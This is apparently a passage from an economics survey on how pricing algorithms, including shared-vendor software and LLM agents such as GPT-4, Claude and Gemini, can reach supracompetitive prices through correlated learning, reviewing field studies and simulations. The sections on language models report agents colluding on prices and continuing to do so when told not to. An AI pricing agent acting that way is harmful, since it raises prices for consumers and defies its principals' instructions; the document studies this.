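Researchers who study trained agents can stop the learning, force one agent to cut its price, or pair an agent with one it did not train against. In a real market, they usually see only posted prices. To show that correlated learning had raised those prices, they would need to know which algorithm each firm uses and whether it receives rivals' prices. They would also need to know which price changes were experiments, because the omitted-variable bias depends on how a firm's experiments correlate with its rival's. They would need each firm's costs to calculate the Nash price. Any measure of demand noise would have to separate shocks that hit one firm from shocks that hit both, because only the former make identical algorithms diverge.

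Shared cost changes can make competitive prices move together. In the running example, if both firms pay k to produce each unit, the Nash price is 0.4 + 0.75k. Suppose k switches between 0 and 0.1 for both firms. Their competitive prices then switch between 0.400 and 0.475 and have a correlation of 1, although neither firm has learned anything false. A high correlation between prices is therefore compatible with competition. But the same correlation could also mislead firms into charging too much, because a firm that fitted a demand curve to these data without its rival's price would estimate a slope of −0.3 instead of −0.9, since its rival's price rose whenever its own did.

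### Sellers on Amazon

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of correlated learning in prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected from Amazon.com for a 2016 paper. A web crawler recorded sellers' prices for best-selling products every 25 minutes, from mid-September to early December 2014 and from mid-August to late September 2015. For each product, Hansen and colleagues took the two highest-listed sellers with Prime shipping, which removed differences in delivery costs and times. They kept the 830 products for which both sellers had changed their prices.

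The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. This resembles the UCB simulations, in which prices were almost independent under heavy noise and often matched under light noise. If noise also explains the pattern on Amazon, products with steadier demand should have more correlated and higher prices. The researchers could not observe sales, so they used the variance in daily new reviews as a proxy for the variance in demand. They compared the quarter of products with the lowest variance to the rest, using two standard tests of whether one group's values tend to be higher.

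| Measure | Products with the steadiest demand | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the top two sellers' prices | Higher | p = 0.09 | p = 0.02 |
| Top two sellers' average price minus the other sellers' average | Higher | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |

Both differences go in the predicted direction, but the difference in correlations is significant at the 5% level in only one of the tests. The prices are also higher only in relative terms. For the median product, the top two sellers charged $1.04 less than the average of the other sellers, and nobody knows how any of these prices compare with the Nash price.

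The proxy has a weakness too. If reviews arrive independently, their variance rises with their average number, so a product with one review a day has a variance of 1 and a product with 100 has a variance of 100. But relative to its average, the first product's daily count fluctuates ten times as much. The quarter of products with the lowest variance may therefore consist largely of slow sellers, whose profits are a noisier guide to the best price.

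Another result is a problem for any explanation based on algorithms, because the correlations were highest in the group with the least evidence of any algorithm. Chen and colleagues had identified sellers that seemed to use algorithms to follow rivals' prices. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs with no such seller, 0.22 for pairs with one and 0.14 for pairs with two. Hansen and colleagues conclude that price-following algorithms do not explain the high correlations. Their own mechanism remains possible, since it involves programs that ignore rivals' prices. But a pair with no identified seller could be two bandit programs, or it could be two shopkeepers who change their prices by hand whenever their common supplier does.

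Hansen and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism is the only possible cause. They acknowledge that they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs, and that the products are not a random sample. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), which also uses Amazon data, studies sellers whose learning algorithms choose prices and advertising together. For such sellers, a price change may also reflect a change in advertising costs, which price data do not include.

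### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations' use of pricing software that became widely available in 2017. This market has far better price data because stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. The study uses these reports, which apps and navigation systems also pass on to drivers.

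The stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Assad, Clark and colleagues' 2021 working paper of the same title covers about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. They looked for breaks in the number of daily price changes, the average size of a change and the speed of response to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if its clearest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other, and about 30% of stations met this criterion. According to Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, the version accepted for publication used four measures, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. In both versions, most breaks occurred in mid-2017, which supports the method.

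Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as better management. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology, and the researchers assume that its decision to do so does not depend on conditions at any single station.

In the working paper, adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by about 9% on average, but the average margin did not change significantly for stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, there was no significant change when one adopted. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 1.2 cents). Clark and Ershov give an increase of almost 40% for markets with two or three stations that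 all adopted, while MSI's (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives 30%. The size of the effect varies between versions, but in all of them margins rise only when every local station adopts.

That pattern makes it unlikely that the software only helped each station predict demand, since a station with no competitor should have gained from that too. It does not show how the programs softened competition, so the researchers examined timing. The table gives their estimates for postcodes with two stations, compared with postcodes where neither station had adopted the software.

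| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Standard error | Change in the chance of following a rival's price cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | 0.4 | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0.6 | +8 percentage points |
| Over 12 months | 3.9 | 1.8 | +23 percentage points |

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned to collude. They note that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed at least 500,000 periods before their profits changed much, which would take more than a year if each period lasted a few minutes. They also treat the delay as evidence against failed learning, citing Hansen and colleagues among others. They argue that if the programs had failed to compete, margins would have been high from the start and might have fallen as the programs improved.

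The delay fits correlated learning as well as learned punishment, because models of correlated learning can also produce a delay before prices rise. Two identical UCB programs in the running example charge the low price in 36% of the first 1,000 rounds and only later settle on the high one. Bandits whose exploration fades can price competitively for a while before their prices rise, and firms that fit a demand curve raise prices step by step as their price histories become more correlated. The delay may also be less sharp than it sounds, because the margin estimates are positive in every period and too imprecise to distinguish a jump after a year from a steady rise, and only early adopters appear in the last row.

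The responses to price cuts are better evidence of learned punishment. Once both stations had adopted, they followed each other's price cuts within five minutes more often, but did not follow price rises more often. The station that usually charged more also stopped undercutting the cheaper one; such undercutting occurred on about 10% of days in markets without adopters. A bandit algorithm that never receives its rival's price could not respond in this way. Some of the increase may come from how the researchers identified adopters, since response speed was one of their criteria, but that would not explain why only responses to price cuts increased.

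Quick matching can make undercutting unprofitable without a price war. In the running example, suppose one firm cuts its price from 0.8 to 0.4 and its rival matches after five minutes. The first firm earns at a rate of 0.24 for five minutes and 0.144 afterwards. Its average over the first 15 minutes is 0.176, already less than the 0.192 it would have earned at 0.8. A program that recorded only its own profits would correctly learn that the cut doesn't pay, because its rival follows every cut. With such rivals, learning from correlated prices and being deterred by a rival's response can lead to the same price.

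The little information the researchers found about the software also suggests that it does not omit rivals' prices. The provider a2i Systems describes an algorithm that feeds competitors' prices into a neural network, and its description mentions no deliberate experiments. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, contrary to a trade magazine's report, and other providers publish even less. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that such information is rarely available. Nobody knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software.

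Another possibility comes from the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), in which simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. The model predicts that margins should rise most when one firm has better technology than its rival. Assad and colleagues tested this prediction and found no significant change in margins at stations where only the rival had adopted algorithmic pricing, so they doubt that the model fits this market.

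### Rents set with shared software

In American rental housing, researchers know which landlords used the same pricing program. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected this information by hand from press releases, archived industry surveys and social media profiles. They matched it to rents and occupancy rates in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software. RealPage's YieldStar and the Rainmaker Group's LRO dominated the market until late 2017.

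Pricing software can raise rents simply by responding faster to the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. The recession results are strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive. The recovery results are ambiguous, because landlords who coordinated would also have charged more and accepted more vacancies. Shared demand shocks would make users' rents move together whether or not they coordinated.

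To separate the two effects, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. If the software only makes rents more responsive, wider local adoption should move its users' rents and occupancy in the same direction. If it coordinates prices, wider adoption should raise rents and lower occupancy. They found the second pattern among users of the same program and no significant effect across the two programs. But they acknowledge that cost shocks shared by users could also produce this pattern.

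Such shocks can come from demand forecasts as well as from repairs or wages. According to a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a landlord who lets a flat now gives up the chance to let it later at a higher rent, and this lost chance is part of the landlord's cost. If the same program predicts strong demand for many landlords, it raises this cost for all of them, and they may all hold out for higher rents without coordinating.

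Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a model of tenants' demand in ten cities and tested whether rents fitted joint or individual profit maximisation better. Before RealPage bought the pricing program LRO in December 2017, joint profit maximisation was the better fit among landlords using the same program. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. The purchase gave RealPage over 95% of users but had no detectable effect on rents, which is consistent with the company's statement that the two systems remained separate. Common ownership of two programs may matter less than whether landlords share a program and its data.

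The estimated difference between joint and individual profit maximisation is $25 per flat per month in 2019, or about $1.26 billion a year for 4.2 million flats. This is somewhat less than the $1.5 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim give. The estimate covers only the effect of price coordination, while the software's overall effect on rents also includes faster responses to the market. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise estimates only the effect of coordination.

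Correlated learning can lead to the same prices as joint profit maximisation. The simulated Boston landlords in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* reached high rents using only their own data. If two identical firms with linear demand ignore each other's prices when estimating that demand, and their prices have a correlation of ρ, their steady price is the one they would charge if each gave its rival's profit a weight of ρ. Calder-Wang and Kim compared weights of zero and one, so landlords who made this mistake with a correlation close to 1 would look like coordinated ones. Users of the same pricing program might well change rents in step, but a program with access to many landlords' data has less reason to omit rivals' rents. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs and say they cannot explain how the coordination arises.

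Pooled data are another explanation. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information may change the rents landlords charge even if each maximises its own profit. They calculate which costs could explain the observed rents under any possible sharing of information. If no plausible cost could, they infer that landlords are deterring each other with threats. This inference assumes that each landlord responds optimally to what it knows. Landlords with a misspecified model do not, so even without threats they could charge rents that no plausible cost would explain.

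### Several clients of one vendor, and automatic repricing

No published field study appears to have measured whether competing firms' price experiments coincide. The available studies of shared vendors measure outcomes. According to Assad and colleagues, a study of online advertising auctions by Decarolis and Rovigatti finds that advertisers pay less, and the platform earns less, when advertisers bid through a common intermediary. Low bidding by learning programs would have the same effect, but the study focuses on the concentration of intermediaries and does not examine how their programs learn.

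Harrington (2024) proposes a test for whether firms agreed with a software developer to adopt its algorithm. In his model, adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if they coordinated their adoption decisions, and does not depend on that number if they decided independently. Correlated learning could produce a false positive. Suppose a firm has nine equally important rivals, and four of them use the same program as the firm and test prices in step with it. When the firm tests a price one cent higher, the average rival price rises by four ninths of a cent. If all nine use the program, the average rises by one cent, which makes the firm's omitted-variable bias larger. Adopters' prices could therefore rise with their number even if each firm had bought the software independently.

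Automatic repricing can also cause competitors' prices to rise together without any learning. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that online sellers that began using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. To avoid price wars, the tools' vendors developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to follow. The study finds these strategies effective. In price data, the joint increases could resemble two bandits switching to a high price in the same round, although here a programmer wrote the increases into the software.

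More informative evidence could come from events that change one firm's information without changing its rivals' costs. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes one in Australia. Coles lost its place on Informed Sources, a platform through which petrol retailers shared price data, after the competition authority settled a case over the service. Researchers can compare prices before and after such an event, although losing access to rivals' prices could both weaken punishment and worsen omitted-variable bias.

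### Why posted prices fit several explanations

If both firms in the running example charge 0.8 for a year, a researcher can't tell why from the prices alone. The firms may be following a grim trigger, in which case neither ever carries out its threat. They may be using UCB programs that have settled on the high price by mistake. Or they may be competing with a cost of about 0.53 per unit, for which 0.8 is the Nash price.

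Occasional price cuts are limited evidence of why prices are high. If both firms charge the low price for a while and then return to the high one, the cause could be coupled Q-learning, a firm punishing an undercutting rival for two periods, or a temporary fall in wholesale costs that reaches one firm slightly before the other.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs one firm to cut its price for a reason unrelated to its rival, its costs or demand. If the rival does not react and the firm earns more, the firm had been missing a profitable price. If the rival reacts and the cut loses money, the threat of a response may be keeping prices high, although a longer cut might still be profitable. Firms in normal operation rarely provide such a test, because they tend to cut prices when costs fall, demand weakens or a rival has already done so.

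## What follows for pricing agents supplied by one provider

When competing firms buy their pricing programs from one provider, that provider makes many of the choices that determine whether the firms' experiments are correlated. Douglas and colleagues warn that programs from a "central distributor" may produce supracompetitive prices simply because they respond alike to the same situations, even if the distributor did not design them to keep prices high.

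Field data from electricity markets show that competitors with a common provider can make similar decisions. Owners of large batteries sell stored power by submitting offers at different prices, and some leave the bidding to outside software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds that batteries with the same provider tend to revise their offers at the same times. Their offers move together most closely when the batteries are in the same region and face the same shortages. The real group also explained the bidding better than any of 500 artificial groups of batteries with different providers but similar capacity. The study attributes the pattern to software that turns shared information about shortages into similar bids. This differs from learning the wrong lesson about the effect of one's own price, although simultaneous revisions make that mistake easier to make.

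### Six things clients may share

The table lists separately each thing that clients of one provider may share. "Inference" marks a prediction that follows from a proof or simulation but that no published experiment appears to have tested.

| Shared by the clients | Higher prices likely | Competitive prices likely | Tests with shared agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Identical UCB programs, little noise | Identical bandits that keep exploring independently | Many simulations |
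| Starting values | Greedy Q-learners with high starting estimates (inference) | The same learners with a low estimate for the high price (inference) | A proof that such learners stay in step, but no test of a provider's defaults |
| Past data | Histories that moved together, in a model without rivals' prices | Histories with independent variation, in a model that includes rivals' prices | Proofs and simulations, but none with pooled client data |
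| Random seeds | Programs that explore at random but draw the same prices (inference) | Separate draws for each client | None |
| Timing of experiments | Tests that coincide, in a model without rivals' prices | Independent tests | Proofs and simulations that assume the correlation |
| Trained weights | Copies that keep a high price against each other | Copies that do not (inference) | One laboratory experiment |

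### Two clients of one UCB pricer

Suppose two firms in the running example, with a Nash price of 0.4 and a monopoly price of 0.8, rent the same UCB program with the same settings. If their profits contain little noise, their records stay nearly identical and both settle on 0.8. If they instead explored randomly and independently from the start, both would end near 0.4, as such firms did in Hansen and colleagues' simulations.

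If a provider adds independent exploration later, the old data delay its effect. After 10,000 rounds, each client has charged 0.4 about 2,000 times, with an average profit of 0.144, and 0.8 about 8,000 times, with an average profit of 0.192. The provider then makes each client pick a random price in 10% of rounds and otherwise charge the price with the higher average. Each client therefore tries 0.4 in 5% of rounds, usually while its rival charges 0.8, and earns 0.235 on average in these trials. Because the average for 0.4 still includes the 2,000 older results, it takes about 1,600 new trials to overtake the average for 0.8. That requires about 32,000 rounds, or 11 months if a round lasts 15 minutes.

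Deleting old data makes this much faster. If the provider keeps only one result for each price, two trials at 0.4 while the rival charges 0.8 are enough, and these take about 40 rounds on average. Once one client starts to undercut, the other sells nothing at 0.8 and lowers its price too.

Both clients then earn 0.144 per round instead of 0.192, a quarter less. A provider that serves both firms therefore has a commercial reason not to correct the mistake, whereas a provider that serves only one of them would want to find the profitable price cut.

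### Shared starting values, records and seeds

Q-learners can also stay synchronized. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) proves that two greedy Q-learners, which always choose the action with the highest estimate, choose the same action in every period if they start with the same estimates. In the running example, matching choices do not always lead to high prices. Suppose the discount factor is zero and both clients start with a higher estimate for 0.4 than for 0.8. They charge 0.4, and its estimate moves towards 0.144. If the estimate for 0.8 started above 0.144, the estimate for 0.4 eventually falls below it, and both clients end up at 0.8. If the estimate for 0.8 started below 0.144, they never try that price.

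One possible default sets the starting estimate for each price to its average profit against a rival that picks at random, which is 0.192 for the low price and 0.096 for the high one. Both clients then charge 0.4 forever. Another default sets all the estimates very high so that the program tries every price, and both clients end up charging 0.8. A provider could therefore raise or lower its clients' prices through a technical setting that none of them would notice.

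*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) treats the starting estimates of pretrained Q-learners as a choice made at deployment. It rescales each program's estimates without changing how they rank prices in any state. Two versions of a program can therefore start at the same price but respond differently the first time profit falls below their estimates.

A provider might also give a new client the records of an existing client in the same market so that its program doesn't have to learn from nothing. In the simulations of Douglas and colleagues, identical UCB programs that started at different times both ranked the high price first in about 38% of runs. But if the newcomer starts with a copy of the first client's records, the two programs have the same records at that point. Without noise, the argument behind the UCB theorem implies that they match in every later round and settle on the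 high price. This is an inference from the proof, which a simulation could easily check.

Shared random seeds could undo random exploration's main protection against supracompetitive prices. A program's "random" choices usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two ε-greedy programs with the same seed and starting time explore in the same rounds and draw the same prices. Without noise, their prices always match, so both estimate that the high price earns more. The proof that such programs learn to compete assumes independent draws, so it does not apply here.

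Noise in profits would not reliably solve this. It can make the firms' records differ, but as long as both rank 0.8 first, neither ever tries 0.4 while the other charges 0.8. Shared seeds could therefore keep two clients charging the high price even in a market noisy enough to make two UCB programs choose different prices.

### Copies of one trained policy

A provider can also train a policy once, stop the learning and install a copy for every client. The frozen copies cannot learn anything false from each other, so any high price comes from their training. Q-learners from separate training runs mostly fail to keep prices high when paired with each other, but two copies of one policy may behave differently.

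Suppose the policy chooses from 15 prices and remembers both firms' last prices. If two copies charged the same price last period, they are in the same state, so their next prices also match. From then on, they can reach only the 15 of 225 states in which both prices match. A policy that learned to charge 1.78 after both firms charged 1.78 will keep charging it against its copy once both have charged it. If the policy and its training partner settled on different prices, the policy may have had little training in the matching states, and the outcome is hard to predict. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained Q-tables, so other researchers could test this by pairing each policy with its own copy.

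The closest existing test is *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a laboratory experiment in which all participants could hand their pricing to the same frozen Q-learning policy, so competitors who both did so used copies of it. Because that policy punishes undercutting, the experiment shows the effect of sharing a punishment strategy, not of correlated learning.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) finds that agents learn higher prices if they keep the same partner during training, and a simple table-based learner reproduced the effect in all 25 additional comparisons. Half of the experimental conditions hide the rival's prices. When agents in these conditions also cannot exchange messages, they cannot react to a price cut, so threats cannot explain their prices. A second test, with unfamiliar partners, also found a significant effect, but the paper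 cautions that this could reflect the general difficulty of facing a new partner. A provider that trains a policy only against its own copy keeps the partner constant in much the same way, and changing partners might lower the prices the policy learns.

Shared weights can reduce competition without learning after deployment if the model sets a different price for each customer. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) studies this risk. Suppose each of two firms uses a model that wrongly classifies 20% of price-sensitive customers as willing to pay a lot. If the models make independent mistakes, 4% of these customers receive high quotes from both firms, compared with 20% if the firms use the same model.

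### Design choices for a provider

Giving each client a separate random seed is the least disruptive safeguard, since it requires no extra exploration. It helps only if the program explores at random, so it barely affects UCB. Replacing UCB with independent random exploration addresses the cause more directly but makes each client charge some unprofitable prices. For asynchronous Q-learners in the running example, competitive prices are guaranteed only if the exploration rate exceeds about 18%.

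Staggering the clients' price tests can also work, but a poorly designed rota pushes prices below the Nash price. For example, two identical firms might each estimate demand without accounting for the other's price, in a market where the Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. If exactly one firm charges slightly more than usual in each period, each firm tests only when its rival charges its usual price. The correlation between their tests is then −1, and the steady-price formula implies a price of 0.50. If each firm instead tests in one period out of ten, and never in the same one, the correlation is −0.11 and the price is 0.64. The bias disappears if each firm tests prices above and below its usual price equally often in the periods assigned to it.

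Light and Wang describe an algorithm by Yang and co-authors in which firms follow a prescribed schedule of experiments and reach the Nash price, so a shared schedule can also lead to competitive prices. But costs may lead providers to test prices simultaneously. Amazon has announced an annual fee and usage charges for outside developers, and Light and Wang note that such charges encourage developers to send updates in batches. They also cite evidence that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night, when sales are low.

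A common provider can include rivals' prices in its demand model more easily than a single firm could, because it sets many of them. Including them removes the omitted-variable bias if the model covers every relevant rival and the prices are not perfectly correlated. It also gives programs with memory the information they need to punish rivals. Forbidding software from using rivals' prices at all would prevent this punishment but preserve the bias. A possible compromise is to use rivals' prices only to estimate the slope of a firm's demand curve, meaning how sharply its sales fall when it raises its own price, and to estimate the intercept from the firm's own sales. Cooper and colleagues showed that firms reach the Nash price when they know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, so this should work if the slope estimate is accurate.

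Synchronous updating would also be practical for the provider, because it knows what several competitors charged and sold. This remedy works better for Q-learners that ignore the future than for patient ones, which can still reach high prices even with it.

The way a provider tests new software can also favor higher prices. Suppose the current version charges 0.4 and a new one charges 0.8. If the provider switches both clients in a market at once, average profit rises from 0.144 to 0.192 and the new version looks like an improvement. If it switches only one client, that client sells nothing and the new version fails. Tests that switch whole markets therefore select software for joint profit, even if each program learns independently. This prediction is based on the profit table, not on observed tests.

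From simulations of battery operators, Abada and Lambin (2023) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator may be able to lower prices by requiring operators to learn separately or by intervening while the programs learn. Timing may also matter, because *Less than meets the eye* (2024) argues that simultaneous experiments and slow revision of estimates cause both the high prices and the apparent punishment among Q-learners, and that the punishment does not cause the high prices.

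Remedies aimed at retaliation do not address these causes. CURB, the method in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, subtracts a penalty from a Q-learner's reward. The penalty grows with how much the learner changes its pricing after its rival departs from the cooperative price. A program that charges 0.8 regardless of what its rival did receives no penalty.

In practice, CURB estimates this difference from recent prices, which could cause false alarms. If one coupled Q-learner cuts its price before the other, CURB might misclassify the second cut as retaliation. CURB also has a component that nudges learners towards competitive prices. This might help here, but the paper supports that component with experiments rather than a guarantee.

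Firms that do not use the provider can limit how high prices go. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. If M sellers use no-regret algorithms, the average market price is at most M/e^(M−1) times the highest allowed price, which is 74% of that price for two such sellers, 41% for three and 9% for five. The bound holds however the other sellers set their prices, so it also covers correlated learners.

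This formula gives no guarantee when there is only one outsider. Collina and colleagues prove a stronger bound for when a single seller leaves an equilibrium, such as one sustained by threats. With ten sellers, the price then falls to at most about a third of the maximum if the seller that leaves earned no more than the median profit. Correlated learners are usually not in equilibrium, so this bound generally does not apply to them.

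### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models raise a different problem, because in current experiments they set prices without updating value estimates. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two firms its own GPT-4 agent for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the short plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the rival was also a program.

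Two versions of the instructions led to supracompetitive prices. The first, which repeated the profit goal, produced higher prices than the second, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices under the second version averaged 1.69, compared with a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. In a 2026 replication with GPT-5.2 and the first version, the average was 1.79.

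Fish and colleagues found behaviour that resembles punishment. With the first version, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, its rival's price was about 0.010 lower in the next period, and the effect faded over several periods. With the second version, the rival's price was only about 0.002 lower in the next period.

Even the larger response seems too weak to deter undercutting. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period, the firm that cuts gains about 9% of a period's profit under the experiment's demand formula. A response of the estimated size would later cost it about 3%. This calculation uses an average response to mostly small price changes, and a larger cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

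An agent may also avoid price cuts because it expects a price war that would never come. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in their runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its recorded insights. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Using sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices by 0.038. The text of a plan therefore affects prices, although only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. When agents were instructed that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

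*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives further evidence on the mechanism from markets with four firms. Each market ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs per combination of models and the models' reasoning set to a minimum. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79% of the possible gain over Nash profits with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT, profits fell below the Nash level, mostly because prices drifted far above the monopoly level.

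After period 30, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 18% and 22% of the time, respectively. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent chose in its first period, although the monopoly price was about 2.05. Each firm in those runs earned about 0.034 per period, but could have earned about 0.54 if it alone had cut its price to 1.80. Permanent competition at the Nash price would have earned each firm 0.08 per period, more than twice as much as it did at 3.00, so the threat of returning to the Nash price could not have made staying worthwhile. The firms in these runs missed a profitable change, as firms with correlated learning do.

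The cause may be different for language models. The UCB theorem requires identical averages and counts, and coupling requires value estimates that programs revise at unequal speeds. A language model with fixed weights has neither, so these two results about correlated learning do not apply to it literally. The closest counterpart to shared starting values is a shared opening price, and Claude opened at 2.50 in every run.

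Omitted-variable bias could still arise if an agent draws conclusions from its own past prices and profits. Suppose two copies in the running example both raise their price from 0.6 to 0.8. Each sees its profit rise from 0.18 to 0.192 and may attribute the gain to its own price increase. The agents in the studies by Fish and colleagues and by Lee could see their rivals' prices, so they had the information to avoid this mistake. Researchers could test for the bias by hiding those prices or by making one agent's price changes independent of the other's.

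Copies of one model do not always choose the same prices. In one run in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identically configured agents opened at $5.00 and $1.80, but both ended near $1.79. All ten runs in that setting ended above the competitive price, with an average final price of $1.80.

Noise lowers the prices UCB programs set, but it has not lowered those set by language models. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that, if anything, added noise made collusion worse among its agents. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when demand changed randomly. But those changes affected both firms at once, and shared shocks would not make identical UCB programs diverge either.

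Mixing models does not reliably reduce supracompetitive pricing either. Across all of Lee's markets, those with several models captured 31% of the possible gain and those with one model 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets split between Gemini and Claude captured 92%, above the 76% average for markets using only one of the two, although this increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Markets with all four models captured only 2%. According to Lee, a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and others found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models. In that study, instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did.

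### Reasoning about a copy

A pricing agent could also choose the high price because it believes its rival is a copy that will make the same choice. It would then compare the profit if both charge 0.8 (0.192) with the profit if both charge 0.4 (0.144). Two UCB programs with matching records make the same comparison using past profits, without any beliefs about each other.

If an agent expects its rival to match its price with probability m, whichever price it picks, it expects to earn 0.192m at 0.8 and 0.24 − 0.096m at 0.4. The high price is better if m exceeds five sixths. The same threshold applies to a bandit algorithm, whose average earnings are higher at 0.8 if the two prices have matched more than five sixths of the time at each price. The two kinds of agent differ when they have accurate data on undercutting. A bandit that earns 0.24 at 0.4 while its rival stays at 0.8 revises its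 average for 0.4 and may start to undercut. An agent that reasons about its copy can accept the same figure and still charge 0.8, because it expects that if it cut its price, its copy would too.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller, visible sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. Under evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence about the prediction, so the player should leave the smaller sum. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the box. Two copies that set prices at the same moment should choose 0.8 under evidential decision theory and 0.4 under causal decision theory.

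*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, 2021) studied learners in such settings, where payoffs can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the 2021 paper proved that learners based on value estimates can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may miss the optimal policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions remain the best given how the environment responds to that policy.

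For two copies that share a policy but draw their prices independently, the best shared policy is to always charge 0.8. That policy is not ratifiable, because a price of 0.4 earns more against a rival that always charges 0.8. Always charging 0.4 is ratifiable. The theorem therefore fits the finding that bandits with constant, independent exploration learn to compete. Identical UCB programs can still settle on 0.8 because their actions match as well as their policies, so neither collects accurate data on what it would earn by undercutting alone.

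In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They learned whichever action had the highest expected payoff in the settings they experienced, without reasoning about predictors or copies. What they learned therefore depended heavily on those settings.

Whether a matched high price is a mistake also depends on who can change the software. For a client that replaces its own program, 0.8 is a mistake because the client can undercut a rival that stays at 0.8. A provider that updates every client at once, however, does choose between 0.192 and 0.144 for each of them.

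The language-model experiments do not show whether agents reason about copies. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee told the agents what set their rivals' prices. A direct test would give agents identical price histories, tell some that their rival is a copy and others that it is a different program, and compare the prices they choose.
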